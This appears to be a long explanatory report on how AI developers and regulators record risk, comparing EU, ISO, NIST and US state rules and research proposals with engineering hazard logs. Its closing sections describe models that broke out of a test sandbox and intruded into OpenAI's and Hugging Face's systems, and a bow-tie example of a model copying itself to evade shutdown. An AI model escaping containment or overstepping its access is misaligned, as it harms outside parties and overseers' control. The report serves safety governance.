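England's clinical safety standards explicitly require a hazard log, but they cover only health and care software. Between 2023 and 2026, standards bodies and legislators wrote rules for AI developers more generally. Most of these rules require a company to record its risks and safeguards, but hardly any require a log with an owner, a status and a signature for each hazard. Most also let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

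### Voluntary standards from NIST and ISO

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. An organisation that follows the framework records how much risk it will tolerate and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each main risk. It then documents the residual risks to buyers and users. NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks but gives no method for adding them up.

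NIST's framework deliberately sets no level of risk tolerance, so each organisation decides whether its own residual risk is acceptable. The framework is voluntary. Unless a contract or a law requires the record, an organisation can leave it out without penalty and doesn't have to show it to anyone outside.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two documents on AI in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. Companies cannot be certified against it. They can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. A certified company must define its risk criteria, assess its risks, plan how to treat them and keep records of each step. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risks. The company must also list the controls it uses and justify those it leaves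 out, much as the MOD keeps dismissed hazards in the log with the reasons.

An outside auditor reads these records, while customers usually see only the certificate. If a record is missing, the auditor can demand a correction, and the company may eventually lose its certificate. The certificate shows that the company has a working management process, not that anyone outside the company has found a particular product's residual risk to be low.

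ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a register built on it can rank a lawsuit and an injury on the same scale. ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this by requiring a separate assessment of an AI system's effects on individuals and society. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is closer to how a safety engineer would define it. A company with a good ISO register therefore cannot assume it covers what the Act requires.

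### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or acts as a safety component in a machine. *Article 9*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider, usually the developer, to run a documented risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adds any that appear in data collected after the sale. It then chooses safeguards in an order familiar to US military engineers, starting with design, then protective measures, then information and training.

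The provider must then show that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The overall judgement covers risks that a log splits among several entries. For example, if a recruitment program has ten independent faults and each wrongly rejects 1 in 500 qualified applicants, the provider must also judge their combined effect, which is that almost 2 per cent of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected.

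Providers must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they set beforehand. They can still choose a lenient threshold, but they should not be able to change it after seeing the results.

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable or how much risk is too much. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original test unworkable and argued for amendments that would bring in reasonableness, costs and benefits, the views of those affected, and guidance from regulators. The final article moved slightly in this direction by covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes hazards that nobody can reasonably design out or warn about, even though a military official would have to sign to accept that kind of hazard.

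Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks it covers as far as "technically feasible", with no explicit cost test. That wording seems closer to "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable", a distinction Lord Justice Asquith drew in 1949. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk in light of ALARP, precaution and proportionality. Until the duties apply, no court can rule on whether a provider may refuse a safeguard because it costs too much.

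The provider must describe its risk management system in its technical documentation, keep the documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market and give it to national authorities on request. For most stand-alone uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems, and many products such as medical devices, need an outside assessor. A provider can be fined for missing documentation, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, and an authority can order a dangerous system off the market.

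None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties were postponed partly because the supporting standards were late. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were still drafting the one on risk management, prEN 18228, when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Once the Commission formally adopts such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate record.

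### The EU code of practice

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had separate duties under the EU AI Act. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. They can show that they have done so through the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 or, if they do not sign it, must show it by other means.

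METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a specimen of the main document that a signatory has to produce. It is written for a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the code. The developer always analyses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it defines tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and lists the safeguards it would need at each tier. It then compares the model with the tiers, allows a margin for uncertainty and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again before proceeding.

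Unlike a cell in a risk matrix, a risk tier usually describes what a model can do rather than how likely an accident is. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A model that solves 18 of 40 such challenges, or 45 per cent, scores below that threshold, but with so few challenges its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. Without a safety margin, the developer could treat the model as below the tier when it may already have reached it.

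METR warns that the code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards it lists may not be enough. Another company could set its cyber tier at forty hours and still record a tier, a test and a decision.

The developer sets out its decision in a model report, which it sends to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, normally before the model goes on the market. The code requires the developer to explain why the risks are acceptable, how it reached that decision, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would stop being true. The closed entry on the pressure vessel needed such a condition: "valid only for compressors of up to 4 cubic metres a minute".

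In METR's version, the developer also runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months. The developer can skip the six-monthly assessment if, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

The public may see only summaries of these reports. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can demand information, test the model, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

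### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act (current wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and Illinois with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). All three concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

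Because the definition is limited to a "single incident", it would not cover a model that killed one person in each of a thousand separate incidents, although many entries in a surgery's hazard log are about harm to one person at a time.

The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, and the table draws on that comparison and on the texts of the California and New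 York laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office agrees | Every quarter, or on another schedule agreed with the state agency |
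| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

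A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework as well as for failing to publish one. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. New York requires a description "in detail", which should make vagueness harder to defend. In both states, a developer may change its framework, including the thresholds, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

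New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that forbade large developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the governor signed the bill in December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that has no such ban. A company that judged a risk unreasonable, said so and released the model anyway would not break any express limit on risk in the new text, though it might break its own framework.

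The summaries on internal use cover a period that product rules usually miss. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A model could therefore go from first internal use to public announcement between two quarterly summaries, and the state would learn of the internal risk only afterwards unless the developer sent an update. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, in a common format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Developers would then update the record when such a change occurs rather than on fixed dates, as the MOD does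 with its hazard logs.

California and New York exempt the internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so the public cannot obtain them. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does give whistleblowers some help. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must send these reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. At NASA, a similar rule might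 have brought Thiokol's concern about cold O-rings to officials above the managers at Marshall.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois answered the objection about verification more directly by requiring an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

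The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state also receives only a redacted copy. The developer keeps the full report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

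Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a shift from documenting a process to demonstrating that it works. An auditor with access to records and staff could find an unfinished assessment or a safeguard that was documented but never put in place, which nobody did for the Nimrod. But the auditor tests whether the company obeyed the law and followed its own framework, so a developer that set its threshold far too high and stayed below it could receive a clean report.

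Other legislators are considering audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. Federal rules could also replace part of the Illinois system. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate any federal requirements at least as strict as its own, so that a developer can comply with those instead.

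### Who accepts the risk

Under the EU code and the three state laws, an AI developer writes its own risk criterion, tests its model against it and decides whether to release the model, without needing an official's approval. In the US military, an official must formally accept a programme's risk, and a North Sea operator cannot start up until the Health and Safety Executive accepts its safety case. American chemical companies have more freedom than either, but they can reject a recommendation from their own hazard study only on grounds that OSHA recognises.

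There are fair reasons for this. Engineers can calculate how much air a relief valve must pass, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. The developer usually knows its model better than any official, and a limit written into law could soon refer to an obsolete test. California's legislators expected even their definition of a frontier model to become outdated, so they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027. Rapid change also affects outside reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent audits but acknowledges that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

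A developer loses money and time if it finds its own model too dangerous to release. Without being dishonest, it can set a high threshold, choose an easy test, read a borderline result such as 18 out of 40 in its own favour, or do all three. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies in other industries have a poor enough record of "checking their own homework" to justify scepticism. They do not think publication alone can solve the problem, because many important details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation.

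Poor measurement is a good reason not to put a single number in the law, but a much weaker reason to give the developer the last word. The Health and Safety Executive can reject a safety case without a formula for every platform, and who decides matters more when the decision depends on judgement. The practical obstacle is a shortage of people who could independently judge developers' safety decisions. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that Illinois requires. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance not yet feasible, including the top level, which would rule out serious deception by the company.

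## Frontier AI developers' registers and risk reports, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers can largely choose how to record their risk decisions. Since 2023, researchers have urged them to borrow registers, matrices and probability estimates from older industries, but the companies have mostly published policies that list dangerous capabilities, and reports on how each new model performed in tests for those capabilities.

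### Ten techniques from other industries

Koessler and Schuett (2023) wrote *Risk assessment at AGI companies* for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build AI that matches or beats people at a wide variety of mental tasks. They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, and chose ten that might help with catastrophic risks. They left out techniques originally developed for hardware reliability, and neither FMEA nor HAZOP is among the ten.

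Bow tie analysis is one of the simpler choices. The analyst writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and places safeguards on the lines between them. One of Koessler and Schuett's examples is a model that copies itself during or just after training.

| Part of the diagram | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causes | The model can reach the training software or extra hardware, or persuades someone to give it access |
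| Safeguards before the event | Isolation from networks; access only with several people's approval |
| Consequences | Copies evade the off switch; nobody knows whether all the copies have turned up, or nobody notices at all |
| Safeguards after the event | Automatic detection of copies; an incident response plan |

The diagram separates safeguards that make the event less likely from those that limit the damage, a distinction that a single "safeguards" column in a register can blur. But it shows each cause leading in a straight line to the event and leaves out interactions. For complicated problems, Koessler and Schuett suggest moving on to STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands. They also warn that attackers could exploit some of these diagrams, so a developer may have good reason to keep a detailed register private.

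They "strongly" recommend risk matrices, with changes. They would add a "global" category above "catastrophic", because "catastrophic" starts at a single death on an existing severity scale for AI. They would also let companies give severity more weight than likelihood. A global accident in the third-highest likelihood category could then have top priority, and a major accident in the highest likelihood category would have second priority. Farmer was similarly cautious about large releases of radioactive iodine.

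Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest rating vulnerability instead, mainly by asking whether safeguards exist and work. A developer can test its own safeguards even though it cannot count the terrorists who might try to get past them. Vulnerability ratings can help a company decide which safeguard to repair, but they don't measure how much harm to expect, because the risks behind two equally weak safeguards get the same rating even if people attack one every day and nobody ever attacks the other.

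Koessler and Schuett left open how companies should document the results of risk assessments. They named risk registers as the traditional tool and called for more research on them. They also stressed that an assessment is worthwhile only if it influences decisions, and noted that acting on the results may take more resources than producing them.

### SaferAI's register

Two years later, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, proposed a register for these companies. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say developers should keep it continuously up to date and use it to tell all employees the status of each risk. They suggest that each entry include a risk owner, the initial and residual risk of the company's riskiest model, an action plan, and two kinds of measurement with the link between them.

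A "key risk indicator", usually a model's score on a test, is a proxy for the size of the danger. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. The developer sets thresholds for the two in pairs, so that if the model reaches a given score, the safeguards must reach a given standard.

The risk tolerance, which is the most risk the developer may take, connects the two. Campos and colleagues would like it to be a number, as in aviation, where the US regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They believe regulators should set the figure through a democratic process. Until then, they want each developer to state its own. No developer had done so explicitly when the paper was written.

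They give a fictional example that pairs a test score with a security requirement. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must protect it against theft to level 3 on a published security scale. This should keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. They do not show the calculation behind the pair, so the figures below are invented.

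| Item in the register | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals steal the model and use it in cyberattacks that cost $500 million |
| Risk owner | Head of security |
| Initial risk | 5% a year |
| Risk indicator and threshold | Cybench score of 60% |
| Control indicator and threshold | Security level 3 |
| Residual risk | 0.5% a year |
| Action plan | Reach level 3 before training ends; outside test of the defences by June |

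Suppose thieves who had the model would have a 10 per cent chance of doing that much damage. Their chance of stealing it in a year is 50 per cent with ordinary office security and 5 per cent at level 3.

Initial risk: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year

Residual risk: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year

The company is within its limit of 0.01. Its next model scores 80 per cent, and experts judge that thieves who had this model would have a 30 per cent chance of causing the damage. With security still at level 3, the risk is now 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is over the limit. To train this model, the company must cut the chance of theft to about 3.3 per cent. Campos and colleagues say that a developer that cannot meet the required standard must pause development. They add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice the developer may have to limit the model's capabilities.

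The damage could also occur without theft. If ordinary customers misusing the first model add another 0.7 per cent a year, the total is about 1.2 per cent, which exceeds the company's limit even though no single entry does. Campos and colleagues recommend treating the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among capabilities.

The 10 per cent figure is the hardest to defend. The paper proposes surveying experts, asking them, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. It concedes that linking test scores to real damage remains difficult. The two thresholds look more precise than the judgement behind them, so an entry should also include the experts' range of estimates and their reasoning.

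The suggested fields lack several that the US military and the MOD require, including those for the signature of the person who accepted the residual risk, past ratings and dismissed risks. Elsewhere in the framework, Campos and colleagues do separate the people who take risks from those who question their decisions. The risk owner is a senior manager who makes decisions, while a chief risk officer runs the process and challenges those decisions without owning any risk. A board committee and internal auditors watch both.

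### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out which chains of events could damage a reactor core and how likely each one is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned this method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators.

The assessors begin by listing the system's "aspects": what it can do, what it knows, what it can connect to or act on, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they imagine the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed and ask what harm becomes possible. This is somewhat like applying the HAZOP guide word "more" to a model's planning ability instead of the flow in a pipe. They look for harm from both competence, where the system succeeds at something dangerous, and incompetence, where it fails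 at something useful.

The assessors then trace each hazard through society step by step. In one example, careless programmers use AI-generated code with security holes. Self-copying scripts exploit the holes automatically, the same weakness appears across many pieces of critical infrastructure, and coordinated attacks eventually cause widespread economic damage. For the relevant steps, they choose severity and likelihood levels from standard bands. The workbook combines these estimates into a report card.

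Wisakanto and colleagues require an entry for each pathway, listing its key assumptions, the quality of the evidence, known uncertainties and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Few hazard logs have a field for that last item, though it would have been useful in several of the earlier examples. A later engineer who read "this rating assumes the alarm and the trip do not share a sensor" would know what to check.

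The required items do not include an owner or whether a risk is open or closed, so they document an assessment but do not track the work that follows. A company could combine them with SaferAI's fields. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That makes sense for deciding which hazards need study, but less so for the final decision to release a model.

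### Estimating the likelihood of unprecedented harm

Many people object that nobody can estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite loss of control over an AI system as a risk with no relevant historical data. They also repeat the warning, familiar from Cox's work on risk matrices, that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision.

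When chemical engineers lack data on a rare accident, they calculate its frequency from those of common equipment failures. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that this method does not transfer well to AI, because nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates and because a model may fail in ways its designers never considered.

They respond by estimating in wide bands, such as factors of ten, and dividing a scenario into steps. This makes the uncertainty visible but does not remove it. For example, if a scenario has four steps and assessors can say only that each has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole scenario is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they partly cancel out, and most of the plausible answers fall within a range of about 170-fold. The errors do not cancel out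 if all four estimates depend on the same mistaken assumption.

Even a range that wide can be useful. On the US military matrix, a catastrophic accident with any probability in that range is rated Medium or Serious, which rules out High and Low.

A better method is available for crimes that people already commit without AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe work by Murray and others that starts from how often criminals succeed today, divides the crime into steps, and uses test scores and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Suppose a ransomware gang attacks 1,000 small firms a year and succeeds with 2 per cent of them, or 20 victims. If AI lets the gang attack 3,000 firms and succeed with 4 per cent, the number of victims rises to 120. Each of these figures is open to challenge, but the method starts from a real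 record, which does not exist for an AI model taking control of its own servers.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a related problem. If an accident could end humanity, its severity appears infinite, so any likelihood above zero gives an infinite risk. The paper recommends the British ALARP test, which weighs the cost of a safeguard against its benefit.

ALARP still requires some estimate of likelihood, because a safeguard's benefit depends on how much it reduces the chance of an accident, but the estimate often need not be exact. If an accident would kill a million people, and society values preventing each death at £2 million, a safeguard that costs £1 million is worth buying if it cuts the probability by more than 1 in 2 million. Experts who disagree about whether the reduction is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 can still agree to buy it.

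The objection is therefore a good argument against putting a single number in a register, particularly for loss of control, but a weak one against recording a range and the reasons for it. A developer that releases a model without any estimate has still accepted some level of risk, and as Campos and colleagues observe, outsiders then have to guess that level from the developer's safeguards.

### Capability thresholds and system cards

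Most frontier AI developers base their decisions on capability thresholds, like the tiers in METR's specimen framework. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies use these thresholds in different ways. Under Meta's 2025 policy, a model that crosses a threshold triggers a decision, such as not releasing it, and the policy describes safeguards only at a high level. Anthropic and OpenAI, in their 2025 policies, tied specific safeguards to each successive threshold. This approach is close to SaferAI's pairs, but without an explicit tolerance, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards at a given threshold are strong enough.

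Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left out the safety margin that EU guidance requires. They also found that developers usually decide about each risk separately and rarely explain how they judge the total risk. Traditional risk managers sometimes accept one risk because they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. It is hard to see how an AI developer could do this across different kinds of harm, since fewer biased answers would not make up for better instructions on building a weapon.

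Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's risks, the tests it underwent and the safeguards around it. Feakins and colleagues think that system cards, test results and articles on safety put developers in a good position to keep hazard logs. These documents contain much of the material a log needs, but a system card covers one model or product at one time, while a hazard log follows one hazard through successive versions. If a model's card describes a weakness and its successor's card does not mention it, a reader cannot tell whether the company fixed the weakness, judged it unimportant or forgot about it. A hazard log would keep the entry and record its status and the reason for it.

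Cards and other release documents also leave a gap in the public record before a model's release. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally, and they cite researchers who suggest that companies may largely lack formal rules for these decisions. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, so the public record may be thinnest for those models.

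### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

After a May 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from SaferAI's proposal. It gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 company-criterion pairs.

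Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best answer to each criterion from the other frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
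| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established practice without solving any scientific problem. At least half of the twelve companies scored zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for the risk executive, which shows that an AI company can at least commit to such a post.

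No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks outside standard categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its promise. In several cases, companies had weakened a commitment from one version to the next without giving a clear reason, a kind of change that an MOD hazard log has a journal to record.

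SaferAI designed the ideal, chose the criteria and awarded the scores, so a low mark partly reflects how far a company is from SaferAI's own proposal. The peer ceiling is more persuasive because it depends on what other companies have already promised. Publishing the reasoning for every score also lets a company dispute it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could score badly despite keeping a careful private register, or score well with a well-written policy and no register.

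### Safety cases and the log beneath them

Some developers and government researchers want a safety case to justify each release. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the University of York's safety engineering tradition, object that most of the cases AI researchers have proposed begin when the model is finished and argue that tests found nothing too dangerous. Aircraft engineers also test their products, but they base their confidence on decisions made throughout the design as well as on test results.

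The Nimrod's safety case also started too late. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety" as well, and want developers to collect evidence about hazards from the start of development. Starting earlier would not fully answer Ziosi and colleagues, who argue that safety cases suit mature technology, and that a convincing argument about known hazards may create false confidence when many hazards are still unknown.

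Some researchers define AI safety cases as covering only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how this definition would treat a model that pursues the wrong goal but has so far done only minor harm. A hazard log can record that fault, because severity is a field in the entry and not a condition for opening one. The fault can be rated "marginal" at first and given a higher rating as the model gains access to more tools.

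Feakins and colleagues briefly show how developers might deal with a remaining risk, using the example of a model with too much knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table sorts their example into the fields of a hazard log. The arrangement and the right-hand column are illustrative and not theirs.

| Field | In the example | What a log would still need |
|---|---|---|
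| Hazard | The model has knowledge useful for such weapons | The version of the model |
| Cause | Its training data included the relevant topics | Which data, and whether anyone could filter it |
| Accident | Not described | Who might use the knowledge, and to do what |
| Initial risk | Not rated | Severity and likelihood, with a range |
| Safeguards | Training on human feedback, then training the model to reason about safety rules | An owner for each |
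| Proof | Not given | Test results, including attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Residual risk | Some harmful answers may still get through | A second rating |
| Acceptance | The risk owner may accept that feedback training makes the model more likely to flatter users | A name, a date and a reason |

The last row contains a different hazard from the first. Flattery is a side effect of the safeguard and does not help anyone make a weapon, so it needs its own entry, cross-referenced to this one. Otherwise, someone who signs off on the flattery risk could appear to have accepted the weapons risk too.

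The safeguards also come from the middle of the usual ranking. Removing dangerous material from the training data would be closer to eliminating the hazard. Feakins and colleagues think there is too much data to do this completely, but Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering can leave a model robustly ignorant of some complex scientific subjects. A log should at least list filtering as an option and, if the developer rejected it, explain why. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training, is less dependable because determined users can often restore the knowledge.

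### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off certain safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the tests in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got around that isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable research model used only internally. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

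Researchers had described this general hazard years earlier. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett listed a model "gaining internet access" and "collaborating with other models" among the dangerous states that a developer should analyse before training. Campos and colleagues warned in 2025 that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, can be dangerous long before its release. These warnings were too general to show that a particular test environment was unsafe, but OpenAI's systems had also produced more specific signs.

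The middle column below follows OpenAI's report. The right-hand column is an invented illustration of how a hazard log might have treated each event.

| 2026 | What happened | Possible entry in a log |
|---|---|---|
| May | AI agents used an internal software service to communicate with one another in unexpected ways | Open a hazard: agents can use a shared service for purposes nobody intended. Name an owner |
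| Early July | Agents compromised the same service, which led to an outage | Raise the likelihood. Stop similar tests until someone confirms the isolation |
| July | Agents used a different, previously unknown flaw in that service to leave the sandbox | Record the accident. Reopen the entry for every test that relies on the service |

A log could have listed the service that agents had already misused twice and later used to escape the sandbox, although it could not have listed the flaw in that service, which nobody knew about. Whether a log would have helped also depends on when OpenAI's staff understood the earlier events. If they understood them at the time, an open entry might have stopped the later tests. If they pieced them together only after the intrusion, they first needed better monitoring to notice the events they should log.

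OpenAI concluded that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another, as chemical engineers require of alarms and trips. It also reported that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company therefore had the right kind of safeguard but, as with the fire pumps on Piper Alpha, it was not active when the danger arose.

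Turning off a safeguard for a test can be reasonable. The technicians in the pressure vessel example did so too, but someone had separately accepted the event risk. A test of an AI model's hacking ability should have the same kind of signed acceptance, from someone who knows which safeguards are off and what still contains the model.

OpenAI plans to set stricter limits on network access, confine running programs more strongly, run regular automated security tests and improve its alerts. It also plans to monitor the models' written reasoning, change how it trains and audits them, and centralise its response to incidents. Each of these actions is still too broad to close in a hazard log. The limits on network access, for example, could become "no route from the test environment to the internet", with a named owner, a weekly break-out attempt to verify it, and a rule that tests with safeguards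 turned off may resume only after someone outside the testing team has signed off.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also examines difficult tasks "without a safe exit". The software flaw and the models' behavior are separate causes of the same accident and need separate lines in the log, as overfilling and corrosion did for the pressure vessel. Repairing the flaw deals with only the first cause, because a model that still uses forbidden methods when it is stuck may find another flaw.

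According to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. It had said the review would take months. The Hugging Face intrusion remained the most severe case it had found.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI. As TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports, he alleges that the attack was foreseeable because the company ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. No court has yet decided the claim. If the case goes to trial, any internal record of the events in May and early July would help Bonta if it showed that nobody acted on an entry, and would help OpenAI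 if it showed a prompt investigation and a reasoned decision to continue, even if that decision turned out to be wrong.

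## Laboratories where AI runs the experiments, 2020 to 2026

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and automated equipment carries it out. People also use "autonomous AI laboratory" to mean an AI company whose own models do much of its research. A self-driving laboratory contains solvents, furnaces and robot arms, so a wrong command can break equipment or start a fire. Its hazard log needs to cover the hazards of a small chemical plant as well as those of an AI product.

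### How the software runs an experiment

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes a repeating cycle. The software starts with a model of existing knowledge, selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for the equipment. The equipment runs the experiment and collects data, and the software uses the data to update its model.

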